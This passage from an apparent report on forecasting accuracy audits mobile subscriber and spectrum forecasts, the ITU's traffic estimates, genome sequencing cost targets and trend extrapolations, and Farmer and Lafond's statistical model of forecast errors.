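All five forecasts were too low, the ITU's by a factor of 2.8. MTA-EMCI's error is slightly overstated because its figure excludes PCS, a newer class of digital service. By June 1999, the mostly rich countries of the OECD had 293 million subscribers, according to the OECD working paper *Cellular Mobile Pricing Structures and Trends*. That already exceeded three of the five forecasts for the whole world in 2000.

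Motorola had doubled its forecast since 1991–92, and the outcome was still 3.7 times higher. Like the IEA with solar power, the forecasters raised their starting point but expected growth to slow at once. A simple trend would have been more accurate. The world had just under 80 million subscribers at the end of 1995, and growth of 48.8% a year gives about 580 million in 2000, a log error of −0.24. But the same rule would have failed over a longer period, giving about 4.3 billion subscribers in 2005, when the actual number was 2.2 billion. The forecasters were right that growth would slow, but they expected it several years too soon.

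Kelly thought caution was understandable but said the errors had been too large. The low forecasts hampered capacity planning and the supply of handsets. They also meant that most operators easily met their business targets.

The Russian communications ministry made a similar mistake when it forecast 9.24 million subscribers in 2005 and 22.2 million in 2010. By its own count, the country already had 18 million at the end of 2002, after growing 2.2-fold in a single year. Gregson (2003) reports in *Russia boasts major mobile growth, but figures differ* that the ministry admitted the forecast was absolutely wrong and called 35 million by 2010 more realistic. Even the revised figure implied growth of less than 9% a year. The consultancy Pyramid Research expected 27 million by the end of 2003, which meant that about half of the increase the ministry now expected over eight years would come in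 the first.

### The forecast of 900,000 Americans

The most famous telecom forecast is also the hardest to verify. In the usual story, AT&T received a forecast in the early 1980s that the United States would have only 900,000 mobile subscribers in 2000, and gave up the business. The actual number was about 97 million, so if the story is true, the forecast was too low by a factor of more than 100.

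Accounts disagree about who made the 900,000 forecast, when it was made and whether it covered the whole world. The business professors Sheth and Sisodia, writing in about 1994, say AT&T's Bell Labs made it "a decade ago" but cite no source. IEEE-USA InSight attributes it to a 1983 study by the consultancy McKinsey for AT&T, while *The Development of Cellular Phones* calls it AT&T's own prediction from that year. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* also names McKinsey but dates the forecast to 1980. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, from the newsletter So What?, describes it as a worldwide forecast.

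The original study, if there was one, does not appear to be public. The number may well be genuine, since it fits the expectations of the time, but it should not count as a data point because nobody can tell what the study covered or assumed without the document.

The claim that the forecast caused AT&T's exit is also doubtful. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle an antitrust case, and its mobile licences went with them. Gregson, in *Breaking Ma Bell*, describes the reasons as the stuff of "urban legend". A lawyer from the government's side recalled that the settlement did not mention mobile phones, and that AT&T executives decided the question in a huddle when a reporter asked about it. One of AT&T's lawyers remembered that the company was casual about the mobile business because nobody saw a future in it. These recollections are compatible with a low forecast, but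 they do not show that one led to the decision.

A better-documented forecast came from Donald Porter, marketing director of the operator Telephone and Data Systems. In early 1984 he predicted "over 2 million subscribers" in the United States by the end of the century, according to RCR Wireless' *25 YEARS* (2008). The prediction seemed boastful when fewer than 50,000 people had signed up, but it was too low by a factor of almost 50, a log error of −3.9. Many early estimates put the country below 1 million subscribers even in 1990, but it passed that mark less than four years after commercial service began in 1983, as RCR Wireless reported.

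American forecasts improved. In 1995 the consultancy EMCI predicted 80 million users in 2000, including PCS users, according to RCR Wireless' *60 MILLION PLUS PEOPLE WILL SUBSCRIBE TO CELLULAR BY 2000, EMCI PREDICTS*. Its log error was only −0.19. Porter forecast sixteen years ahead and EMCI five, but the shorter horizon does not explain all of the improvement, because Porter's error averages −0.24 per year of forecast and EMCI's −0.04.

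The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, was much vaguer that year, saying that "double digit annual growth rates" should be anticipated for the next several years. Subscriber numbers had been growing by 40 to 50% a year, according to *Telecommunications* (1995), testimony from Congress's auditors at the GAO. Any rate from 10 to 99% would have made the FCC right, so its success is weak evidence of skill.

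### A false growth rate for the internet

In the late 1990s, people in the industry often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every 100 days. *Overestimating Wireless Demand* (Mehta and Musey, 2015), a law review article by a doctoral student and the founder of a consultancy, attributes the claim partly to false reports by the network operator WorldCom. Companies kept their traffic figures secret, and WorldCom was unusually well placed to know them, so officials and journalists repeated the claim without hard data. Companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable, and many went bankrupt.

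Anything that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year and about 300,000-fold in five years. By comparison, mobile networks carried almost 300 times as much data in 2021 as in 2011, according to Ericsson (2021), the Swedish maker of network equipment.

WorldCom's claim was a false measurement, not a forecast, so a planner who used it would have made badly wrong forecasts even with a sensible method. The subscriber forecasts had a different fault. The forecasters knew roughly how fast the market was growing but assumed that growth would soon slow.

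### Forecasts of a spectrum shortage

Mobile networks send data over radio frequencies, and governments decide which frequencies networks may use. The available range, or spectrum, is measured in megahertz (MHz). An operator can handle more traffic by using more spectrum, building more masts, installing more efficient equipment or moving traffic onto Wi-Fi. A forecast of spectrum needs therefore has to estimate both how much traffic there will be and how much of it each megahertz can carry. Moving existing users off a band has taken 6 to 13 years in the United States, so regulators have to plan far ahead.

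In 2010 the FCC's National Broadband Plan called for another 300 MHz of spectrum for mobile broadband by 2015 and 500 MHz by 2020, on top of the 547 MHz already available. In a supporting technical paper, the FCC calculated that the country would be 275 MHz short by 2014. Its traffic estimate was the average of three outside forecasts, the highest from the equipment maker Cisco and the other two from the research firms Coda and Yankee Group.

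Mehta and Musey found that traffic grew more slowly than the FCC had projected. The FCC had projected a spectrum shortfall if no new spectrum became available. That condition roughly held, because operators made little use of spectrum allocated after a 2008 auction. They even left parts of their older allocations idle, and some brought back unlimited data plans, which would make little sense in a severe shortage.

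Mehta and Musey also make a rough calculation from Verizon's fourth-generation network, which carried about 20% of US mobile traffic on 22 MHz until the end of 2013. At that rate, about 100 MHz would have been enough for the whole country, compared with the FCC's projection of at least 524 MHz. The calculation probably exaggerates the FCC's error because it uses a national average, while spectrum runs short in the busiest places at the busiest times. Other operators also still needed frequencies for older phones.

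In 2006 the ITU endorsed an estimate that 1,280 to 1,720 MHz of spectrum would be needed by 2020, which it had derived from a mixture of industry and research forecasts. Even the lower figure exceeded the 1,047 MHz that the American plan would have provided in total. A second ITU report, in December 2013, built on the first and put the need at up to 1,960 MHz in areas of high demand.

Youell (2014), in *Spectrum demand projections*, an article for the news service PolicyTracker, reported that the ITU's latest estimate was at least 100 times too high, according to new research. That factor makes sense only for the traffic forecast behind the estimate, because a hundredth of 1,960 MHz is less than Verizon's network alone was using. According to the analyst Tim Farrar, whom Mehta and Musey cite, the ITU's forecasts implied that a typical square kilometre in 2020 would have 100 times the demand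 of the square kilometre around the stadium during the 2014 Super Bowl.

The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, was among those who defended the ITU by arguing that its estimates allowed for peak demand. That is a fair reason to set a requirement above what average traffic would suggest, but it is a weak answer to Farrar, because the Super Bowl is itself an extreme peak.

In June 2013 the British regulator Ofcom released a forecast that it had commissioned from the consultancy Real Wireless. The forecast put data demand in 2020 at 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) per square kilometre. After criticism, the final version of March 2014 gave 10 terabytes, a thousandth as much. Ofcom did not explain the change and said it planned no further work because the report had "served its purpose". A petabyte is exactly 1,000 terabytes, so the most likely cause is a mistake with units, which would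 be evidence of poor checking rather than of a tendency to overestimate.

In all three cases the regulator's traffic figures came mainly from outside sources. Equipment makers gain from high forecasts. In a later ITU report, the two highest traffic estimates came from Cisco and Alcatel-Lucent, and the two lowest came from research firms. But reliance on industry cannot by itself explain the overestimates, because industry also produced most of the low subscriber forecasts of the 1990s. In 1995 Ericsson and Motorola, which both sold mobile equipment, made the highest and lowest forecasts on Kelly's list.

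### How biased was Cisco?

Julius Genachowski, then chairman of the FCC, cited Cisco's yearly forecasts of data traffic to justify clearing 500 MHz of spectrum. Mehta and Musey checked seven editions of the forecasts and counted 19 overestimates and 10 underestimates. The overestimates were also larger on average, at 103 petabytes a month compared with 81.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if all 29 errors were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time, and the overlap between editions makes a chance result even more likely. Mehta and Musey also scored the forecasts partly against Cisco's own later projections, which could be wrong. An average in petabytes also gives the most weight to the latest years, when traffic was heaviest.

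In February 2012, Cisco predicted that Western European mobile traffic would reach 366 petabytes a month by December. A year later, it put the December figure at 181 petabytes. The forecast looked only ten months ahead but was about twice the later estimate, which suggests that Cisco may have misjudged the level of traffic at the time as well as its growth. Cisco cut its global forecast by about a quarter in its next two editions. It blamed limits on data plans, the shift of traffic to Wi-Fi and slower growth in mobile laptops.

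Mark Falcon, head of economic regulation at the British operator Three, told a conference that he did not really believe the predictions of exponential growth and that few others did either. PolicyTracker's *Three questions the “data tsunami” narrative* notes that operators rarely said so. At the same event, a Telefónica executive argued that the coming shortage would be too severe for Wi-Fi and small masts to solve.

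### Does low traffic mean low demand?

George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, objected to judging these forecasts by traffic. When a network fills up, its operator can raise prices, cap usage or slow down heavy users, so people use less data than they would like. Traffic will therefore always be below demand, and a correct forecast of demand can look too high. In the worst case, the predicted shortage occurs but holds traffic down, which makes the forecast look wrong.

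Some evidence supports this. After American operators began replacing unlimited plans with capped ones, the share of traffic from the top 1% of users fell from 52% in 2010 to 18% in 2014. Part of that fall must be due to growing use by everyone else, but Cisco named the new plans as one reason for cutting its forecasts.

Mehta and Musey reply that the forecasts were of traffic, since they usually allowed for prices and network capacity. They also argue that rationing by price was not the main way operators coped. Operators absorbed a huge increase in traffic with little new spectrum, and the return of unlimited plans suggests that they had capacity to spare. Higher prices may have had more to do with profit after a series of mergers. They also question whether demand at a price of zero is a sensible guide to policy, because people will use free data for things they barely value.

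The reply works well against anyone who uses Ford's objection to defend Cisco, which set out to predict traffic and got it wrong. It is less conclusive for the FCC's shortfall, because nobody can directly observe how much spectrum a country would have needed, and one company's idle frequencies do not help a congested rival. Still, a shortage of 275 MHz should have left clearer signs than Ford could point to in the traffic data, and the operators' behaviour makes it unlikely that the country was anywhere near that short.

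### Did the ITU overcorrect?

Mehta and Musey suggest that the ITU's high estimate of 2006 was partly a reaction to having been too low before, but the dates do not fit well. The ITU made its low traffic projections in 2005, and the report that acknowledged the error came out in 2011. ITU staff might have noticed the problem within a year, but Mehta and Musey give no evidence that they did.

The 2013 requirement is a better candidate for overcorrection because it followed the acknowledgement, but its upper figure of 1,960 MHz is only 14% above the 1,720 MHz estimated in 2006. Overcorrection could explain that increase, but the 2006 estimate was already high.

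The low and high figures also measure different things, since the 2005 projections were of traffic and the 2006 estimate was of spectrum. An agency can expect too little traffic and still ask for too much spectrum if it underestimates how much data each megahertz will carry. The ITU's errors did change sign, but this does not show that the same forecasters went from pessimism to optimism about the same quantity.

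### The ITU's estimates for 2025 and 2030

The ITU's later traffic estimates allow a cleaner test because traffic is measurable. *IMT traffic estimates for the years 2020 to 2030* (ITU, 2015) published three sets of figures, from China, Ericsson and Nokia. The Chinese estimate, the most specific, put world mobile traffic in 2025 at 543 exabytes (EB) a month, or 607 EB including traffic between machines. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.

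Actual traffic at the end of 2025 was 146 EB a month, according to Ericsson's *Mobile data traffic outlook*, or 203 EB including fixed wireless access, which is home broadband delivered over a mobile network. The categories do not match exactly, but the estimate was 3.7 times too high if we compare the two lower figures and 3 times too high if we compare the two higher ones. The log errors are 1.3 and 1.1, about as large as those of the 1995 subscriber forecasts but in the opposite direction.

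The estimate for 2030, 5,016 EB a month including machine-to-machine traffic, looks worse. It is almost ten times the 515 EB a month that Ericsson now expects in 2031. Ericsson's *Mobile network traffic Q2 2026* reports that traffic passed 220 EB a month in that quarter. Traffic would have to double every year to reach the 2030 estimate, but it is currently growing by 23% a year.

The Chinese forecasters had fitted a curve to the growth rates of 2005 to 2012, when traffic rose from 0.9 to 885 petabytes a month. Growth had slowed to 48% in 2012, yet they forecast growth of about 54% a year throughout the 2020s. Extending the 48% rate from 2012 would have given about 148 EB a month in 2025, close to the measured 146 EB. That match is mostly luck, since extending the average growth rate over all seven years would have given about 320,000 EB.

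The other two contributors were more cautious. Ericsson called its figures a scenario, "not a forecast", because they rested on assumptions that might change. Nokia expected traffic to grow between 26-fold and 70-fold from 2020 to 2030. The ITU concluded that traffic would grow between 10-fold and 100-fold over the decade, without choosing among the three contributors' figures.

That range corresponds to growth of between 26% and 58% a year. Actual growth, including fixed wireless, averaged about 25% a year from the end of 2021 to the end of 2025, which is close to the bottom of the ITU's range but well below the 39% a year implied by Nokia's lower figure. If growth slows as Ericsson now expects, even the ITU's lowest figure will probably prove too high. The ITU's range was also too wide to help planners much, since a network built for 100-fold growth would have ten times the capacity of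 one built for 10-fold growth.

Forecasters in both periods misjudged when growth would slow. Those in 1995 expected subscriber growth to slow sooner than it did, and the 2015 Chinese estimate had data growth slowing later than it did.

### What regulators assume now

Regulators still depend on industry for these numbers. In *Mobile data traffic* (2025), the Swiss regulator ComCom cites Ericsson's regular market report and states that annual growth in world traffic fell from nearly 100% in 2018 to between 20 and 25% in 2024. The ITU still listed its 2015 estimates among the references in its 2023 framework for the next generation of mobile networks, when traffic was already far below those estimates. The listing does not show that anyone still plans around them.

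Ericsson's forecasts have been both too low and too high. In June 2022 it predicted that mobile data traffic, excluding fixed wireless, would reach 282 EB a month by 2027, according to Capacity's *Carriers ‘face 282EB a month demand’ for mobile data by 2027* (2022). Traffic would now have to grow by 39% a year to reach that level by the end of 2027. On Ericsson's current outlook, it will reach it in about 2030.

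More recently, Ericsson's forecasts have been slightly too low. In November 2025 it expected total traffic of 197 EB a month that year and 482 EB a month in 2031, as Converge Digest reported. Traffic reached 203 EB a month at the end of 2025, and Ericsson has since raised its 2031 forecast to 515 EB. Growth in the year to mid-2026 also exceeded its expectations, with India and North America contributing most.

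## Planning records from genome sequencing

Energy agencies and telecom regulators repeatedly published figures for the same quantity, but genomics planners rarely did. Most of their numbers are budgets or targets rather than forecasts. The few real forecasts missed in both directions, so the record does not show a persistent bias. It does include an unusually detailed series of actual costs, so sequencing is a good test of how well a planner would have done by extrapolating a simple trend.

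DNA is a string of chemical units called bases, and sequencing means reading their order. A human genome has about 3 billion bases. The Human Genome Project, an international effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to read nearly all of them.

### From $100 million to $3 billion

Estimates of the Human Genome Project's cost rose thirtyfold in three years. The figures below come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* and Cook-Deegan's *The Human Genome Project*, a history of how the budgets came about.

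| Date | Who | Estimate | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Workshop at the University of California, Santa Cruz | About $100 million over 10 to 20 years | One sequencing institute |
| December 1985 | Charles DeLisi, US Department of Energy | $100–150 million a year for just over a decade | A national sequencing project |
| June 1986 | Walter Gilbert, Harvard | About $3 billion | The sequence, at $1 a base |
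| 1988 | National Research Council | $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion | Maps, sequencing, other organisms, new technology and data |

The project grew between the two estimates, so the increase doesn't show that the first was a gross underestimate. The Santa Cruz group estimated the cost of a single institute, while the 1988 committee estimated the cost of a national programme that would also map the genome and study simpler organisms such as yeast. The 1985 figure may also reflect the money the university hoped to get. Its chancellor proposed the institute partly to win back a $36 million donation that had fallen through, and the workshop put the building cost at $25–40 million.

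Politics influenced the later figures as much as engineering did. In February 1987, advisers to the Department of Energy were discussing $20–40 million a year, the most they thought politically feasible. The biologist Leroy Hood arrived late with a list of technologies costing $200–300 million a year, and the group settled on $200 million. The National Research Council committee started with options of $50, $100 and $200 million. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, objected that members would pick the middle one and added a fourth option of $500 million. The committee chose about $200 million.

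Three advisory groups produced similar budgets, but Hood sat on all three, and Cook-Deegan describes the estimates as "highly subjective intuitions". The group run by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was the most candid about how weak the estimates were. Its analysts decided that they could not project costs more than five years ahead, and that even estimates beyond two years were highly suspect.

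Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that the Human Genome Project finished two years early and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. That is within about 10% of the budget, but it is little evidence of forecasting skill, because projects funded by yearly appropriations tend to spend what they get.

The cost of the human sequence alone, about $450 million or 15 cents a base, is a better test. Against that figure, the 1985 estimate was too low by a factor of 4.5 (a log error of −1.5), and Gilbert's estimate a year later was too high by a factor of 6.7 (+1.9). Adjusting for inflation would shrink the first error and enlarge the second. The $450 million also understates the full cost of the sequence, because other parts of the project paid for the maps and much of the technology.

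### Cheaper than the target

*Genome Project Turning Out To Be A Bargain* (Boyd, 1995) reports that the project had spent $871 million by 1995, compared with the $1 billion planned for its first five years. Sequencing cost about 50 cents a base, and some scientists thought they could finish it for 10 cents a base.

In 1998 the project's leaders set a target of sequencing 500 million bases a year at under 25 cents per finished base. A finished base is part of a sequence that has passed a strict accuracy standard. By November 2002, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the laboratories were sequencing over 1,400 million bases a year at under 9 cents each. They beat both parts of the target by a factor of about 2.8.

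This does not show that the planners were too pessimistic. Congress could use the published goals to judge the project, so the project's leaders had good reason to choose goals they could reach. The target required only that the cost fall to half of what Boyd had reported three years earlier. The scientists who spoke of 10 cents in 1995 came closer to making a real forecast, and they were nearly right.

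Optimists also made mistakes. In 1987 some scientists predicted that sequencing would cost "only a few pennies a base". Cook-Deegan, writing about four years later, called this clearly wrong. But by September 2001 a draft-quality human genome cost about $95 million, or 3 cents a base. The prediction was wrong in 1991 but right by 2001, so it can't be scored without a target date.

### The $1,000 genome

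The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the American effort, began funding new sequencing methods in 2004 to bring the price of sequencing a genome down to $100,000 within about five years and $1,000 within about ten.

By the institute's own figures, the cost of a genome met the first target on time, falling from $108,065 in July 2009 to $70,333 in October. It was still $5,731 in October 2014 and first fell below $1,000 in February 2019, more than four years too late for the second target. However, Labiotech's *The past, present, and future of genome sequencing* notes that the equipment maker Illumina introduced what it called a $1,000 genome in 2014, which would have met the second target on time.

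Even so, the targets were far closer to what happened than a projection of the trend at the time. From September 2001 to October 2004, the cost fell by 41% a year, from $95.3 million to $18.5 million, and the table extends that rate.

| Date | Trend of 2001–04 | Target | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | $1.3 million | $100,000 | $70,333 |
| October 2014 | $91,000 | $1,000 | $5,731 |

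For 2014, the cost projected from the trend was 16 times too high, while the target was almost 6 times too low, so a planner in 2004 would have done better to rely on the target. This case doesn't support a general rule, because the $1,000 genome is famous partly for having succeeded. The IEA's roadmap for solar thermal power was also ambitious, and the industry fell far short of it. NHGRI also funded the research that its targets called for, which may have helped to meet them.

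### Extending the trend

The institute's cost series runs from September 2001 to May 2022, so it allows a longer test. The institute's dataset gives a genome cost of $525 for 2022, which both Komadina, in *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*, and HolonIQ's *Average cost of sequencing a human genome, 2001-2022 (USD Millions)* (2023) quote. Wetterstrand and LoTempio print $562 for May 2022, but their list of genome costs slips by three rows from May 2016 onwards. The genome costs match their separate list of costs per million bases only when moved back three reports, which places the $562 in August 2021.

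The rule is the simple trend benchmark from the first section. From September 2001 to October 2007 the cost fell from $95.3 million to $7.15 million in 6.08 years. The yearly change is

ln(7.15 / 95.3) / 6.08 = −0.426

which is a fall of about 35% a year. January 2012 is 4.25 years later, so the forecast is

$7.15 million × e^(−0.426 × 4.25) = $1.17 million

The actual cost was $7,666. The forecast was 153 times too high.

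A planner who saw this and switched to the recent trend would have made an even larger error in the opposite direction. The cost fell by 78% a year from January 2008 to January 2012. Extending that rate to May 2022 gives about 0.15 cents per genome.

| Trend used | Yearly fall | Forecast for | Forecast | Actual | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | 35% | January 2012 | $1.17 million | $7,666 | +5.0 |
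| January 2008 to January 2012 | 78% | May 2022 | $0.0015 | $525 | −12.8 |
| September 2001 to January 2012 | 60% | May 2022 | $0.62 | $525 | −6.7 |
| September 2001 to October 2007 | 35% | May 2022 | $14,400 | $525 | +3.3 |

The second error is much larger mainly because the forecast extends further ahead. Per year of forecast, the first two errors are almost the same size, at +1.18 and −1.24. Using the whole record up to 2012 roughly halves the log error, but the forecast is still 850 times too low. For 2022, the pre-2008 trend would have been more accurate than both trends using newer data.

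These errors are much larger than those in the earlier audits. Nobody at the institute is known to have published either extrapolation, so the errors show how a mechanical rule would have failed, not how planners did. Estimating how often such rules fail this badly would require backtests across many technologies, since this is only one series with one dramatic break.

### Why the trend broke

The figures in the series up to October 2007 come from Sanger sequencing, which reads fragments of 500 to 600 bases in thin tubes called capillaries. Those from January 2008 onward come from second-generation machines, which read far shorter fragments but process vast numbers of them at once.

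Short fragments are harder to fit together, so laboratories have to read each part of the genome more times. The average number of readings is called coverage. NHGRI assumed a coverage of 6 for Sanger sequencing, 10 for the first second-generation machines, which it used for a single report in January 2008, and 30 from April 2008. It then calculated

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

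In October 2007, sequencing a genome cost $397 × 3,000 × 6, or $7.15 million. In April 2008 it cost $15.03 × 3,000 × 30, or $1.35 million. In those six months the price of reading a million bases fell 26-fold, but the price of a genome fell only 5-fold.

The change of definition therefore makes the break look smaller. Measured per million bases, the first extrapolation would have been about 760 times too high, not 153. The adjusted series is still the better guide for a planner who wants usable genomes, because thirty readings of short fragments are roughly as useful as six readings of long ones.

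The benchmark test is too lenient on forecasts of $1.2 million made in late 2007. It counts them as unlucky because a simple trend gave the same figure. But second-generation machines had been on sale since 2005, and NHGRI often collected performance data on new machines before its centres put them into production. The people running the centres could expect these machines to replace the older ones. Anyone who fitted a curve to the published costs would have missed this, because NHGRI left the second-generation machines out of the cost series until 2008.

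The slowdown after 2012 also led to a mistake. Between April and October 2012, the cost of a genome rose by 12%, to $6,618. Grant reports in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* that the biologist Neil Hall responded by saying researchers would have to "stop promising a future of cheap genomes". The cost stayed between about $4,000 and $6,600 until April 2015. It then fell by two-thirds in one quarter, to $1,363, when the centres began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a system that ran many machines in parallel.

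The institute's public charts compare this record with Moore's law for computing, under which costs fall by about 29% a year. In 2009, during the steepest part of the decline in sequencing costs, the physician Alan Guttmacher told health educators that sequencing had "put Moore's law to shame". November (2018), in *More than Moore's Mores*, argues that such comparisons helped persuade Americans to wait for medical benefits that were slow to arrive. From January 2012 to May 2022, sequencing costs fell by about 23% a year, slower than Moore's law.

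### What a genome costs in practice

The series estimates the cost of a hypothetical genome. In most years the institute took its average cost of reading DNA of any kind, including chicken and sea urchin DNA, and calculated what a human genome would cost at that rate. Real projects could cost more. In October 2005 the series put a human-sized genome at $13.8 million, but the dog genome, which is similar in size and was published that year, had cost about $30 million. Part of the difference arose because the dog project began when prices were higher.

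The series also excludes the costs of quality control, developing new methods, managing individual projects, computer equipment and most data analysis, including the interpretation of a patient's results. It includes staff, chemicals, overheads and machines, with the price of each machine spread over three years. Reports from the project's last years counted the development of technology and software, but later reports separated it out, so some of the early fall in cost may come from this change in accounting.

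Finally, the low cost of later genomes depends on the expensive first one. Since 2008 the figures have been based on the assumption that a laboratory can align its fragments with the existing human reference sequence. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say the $1,000 genome is really a "$1000 alignment". Assembling a genome without a reference sequence costs more.

*Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* gives a typical research price of about $600 per genome for 2023–25, and about $200 on Illumina's NovaSeq X at full capacity. The Chinese company MGI announced a price below $100 in 2023. The lowest advertised price is now $80, from the American company Ultima Genomics, which launched a newer series of machines in February 2026, according to Front Line Genomics. These are mostly manufacturers' figures for very large volumes, and they usually exclude the costs of preparing the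 sample, storing the data and interpreting it, which matter more as sequencing gets cheaper.

A complete clinical test costs about $3,400. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, a review of published studies, found a range of £2,114 to £4,423 per genome in 2024 prices. Sequencing itself may now account for as little as a fortieth of the total. A hospital that based its budget on a perfect forecast of sequencing costs would still have badly underestimated its bill.

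### Forecasts of genomic data

The second planning question was how much data cheap sequencing would produce. In *Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?* (2015), Stephens and colleagues estimated that laboratories could sequence between 100 million and 2 billion human genomes by 2025, requiring 2 to 40 exabytes of storage a year. Like the ITU's range for mobile traffic, these ranges are too wide to help much in buying equipment.

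The upper figure of 2 billion genomes was far too high. At $200 each, they would have cost $400 billion, and the price fell to $200 only near the end of the decade. Ultima's UG100 can sequence about 30,000 genomes a year, so one machine would have needed about 67,000 years to sequence them all.

The lower figure of 100 million genomes was probably too high as well. Between 2001 and May 2022, the centres that NHGRI funded read about 20 million billion bases, enough for some 221,000 human genomes at a coverage of 30. The lower figure is about 450 times that number. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because other laboratories and companies have sequenced many genomes too. The storage forecast depended on the number of genomes, so it was probably also too high.

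The institute's cumulative output doubled about every five months from January 2008 to January 2012, then about every 22 months over the next three years. A forecast that extended the earlier rate to May 2022 would have been more than a million times too high. Costs had stopped falling quickly, and the institute was also cutting its sequencing budget, from $110 million in 2011 to $73 million in 2015. Forecasting data volume therefore requires estimating future funding as well as future prices.

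### Frequent reports in place of long forecasts

NHGRI largely avoided the need for long-term cost forecasts by checking costs often and keeping its funding flexible. It held a workshop on costs in late 1998 and collected its first formal reports in October 2001. The centres reported every six months at first, and later every three, listing what they had produced and what it had cost. From 2005 they also reported which machines they were using. After 2015 the institute added monthly reports on individual samples.

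The reports were useful because NHGRI could act on them. It used cooperative agreements, which let its staff help direct the work as it went along. Under an ordinary research grant, officials receive a yearly report and have little say in the work. Under a contract, they must specify the product in advance, which is hard when next year's machines may be completely different.

The project's planners had learned to work this way while mapping the genome, before large-scale sequencing began. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson recount in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* that by 1991 people doubted whether researchers could produce a genetic map as detailed as the plan required. Officials started an effort to make a coarser map as a stopgap. A new kind of genetic marker soon made the stopgap unnecessary, and by 1994 researchers had a map that exceeded the original goal. The institute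 then cut its funding for genetic mapping and moved its researchers on to the next stage. Planners had been too pessimistic in 1991, but the mistake did little harm because they could reverse it within a few years.

The agencies revised their overall plans just as readily. The first five-year plan took effect in 1990, and they replaced it in 1993. The cost reports also showed when a new kind of study had become affordable. In 2011, for example, the institute set up research centres that relied on cheap sequencing of the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, to study rare inherited diseases.

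This favourable account comes from people who ran the system, since Wetterstrand managed the cost data and co-wrote both histories. No comparable project relied on long forecasts, so nobody can say how much the reports saved. But the approach makes sense for equipment an organisation expects to replace after about three years. It would help much less with a power station that runs for decades, or with radio spectrum that takes years to clear, because most of the money would be spent by the time the reports revealed a mistake.

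## Backtests across many technologies

Researchers have backtested simple rules with thousands of forecasts across dozens of technologies to find out how often the rules fail as badly as they would have for DNA sequencing. These large backtests compare the rules with outcomes and with each other, but not with any institution's forecasts for the same technologies. They can therefore show how accurate a simple rule usually is, but not directly that it is more accurate than an agency's forecasts. Solar power is the main case in which researchers have compared the two.

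### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond work with the logarithm of cost, y. Each year it changes by the constant rate from Moore's law, μ, here called the drift, plus a random shock, n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, K, differs between technologies. Each year's cost builds on the previous year's, so a shock is permanent. If a shortage raises the cost by 10% this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%. Forecasters using the older method fit a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and expect the cost to return to that line after a shock.

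As in the simple trend benchmark, the forecaster estimates the drift as the average yearly change over the past m years:

estimated μ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

The forecast for τ years ahead is the current y plus τ times the estimated drift. It can go wrong because new shocks accumulate and because the estimated drift differs from the true one. Together these give

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

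The τ term comes from new shocks. The variances of independent shocks add, so ten years bring ten times the variance of one year, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of m shocks has variance K²/m, and an error in the yearly rate is multiplied by τ over τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, error in the drift adds more variance than new shocks do.

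Suppose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1 on a natural-log scale, and a forecaster uses 20 years of past data to look 10 years ahead. The standard error of the forecast is then 0.1 × √(10 + 10²/20), or about 0.39. Since e^0.39 is about 1.5, roughly two-thirds of outcomes should be within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast, and 95% within a factor of about 2.1.

In practice the forecaster also has to estimate K. This multiplies the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated variance, by (m−1)/(m−3). The factor is 1.12 with 20 past years of data and 2 with five. Estimating K also means that the errors follow Student's t distribution, in which large errors are more likely than in a normal distribution.

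### The correction for correlated shocks

Shocks in real cost data are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another, partly because many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, which blurs one year's shock into the next. Farmer and Lafond therefore add a share, θ, of the previous year's shock:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

The v terms are independent shocks with variance σ², and the variance of the yearly changes is K² = (1 + θ²)σ². If the forecaster keeps using the same simple rule, the variance of the error is σ²A*, where

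A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

Setting θ to zero gives the earlier formula. Most of the cost series are too short to estimate θ separately, so Farmer and Lafond use one value for all technologies. Averaging the rough estimates for individual technologies gives 0.25, but 0.63 best matches the errors in the backtest. They use 0.63, which means they fitted this one number to the errors it is meant to predict.

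Setting θ to 0.63 raises the standard error in the example from 0.39 to 0.52, and the factor from 1.5 to 1.7. The table gives the factor for other cases, again with K set to 0.1 and treated as known.

| Past years used | Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
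| 20 | 20 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

### How the rules performed

Nagy and colleagues tested several proposed laws of technological progress on their 62 technologies. Moore's law and Wright's law forecast best and were roughly tied. More complicated formulas often did worse, because a short series contains too little information to estimate extra parameters. But Nagy and colleagues used the straight-line method, and Farmer and Lafond found its short-term forecasts less accurate on average than those of the random walk.

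Farmer and Lafond made every forecast that their data on 53 technologies allowed, using six years of costs each time and looking up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts, many of which overlap. To account for the overlap, they simulated datasets with the same structure, made the same forecasts from them, and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

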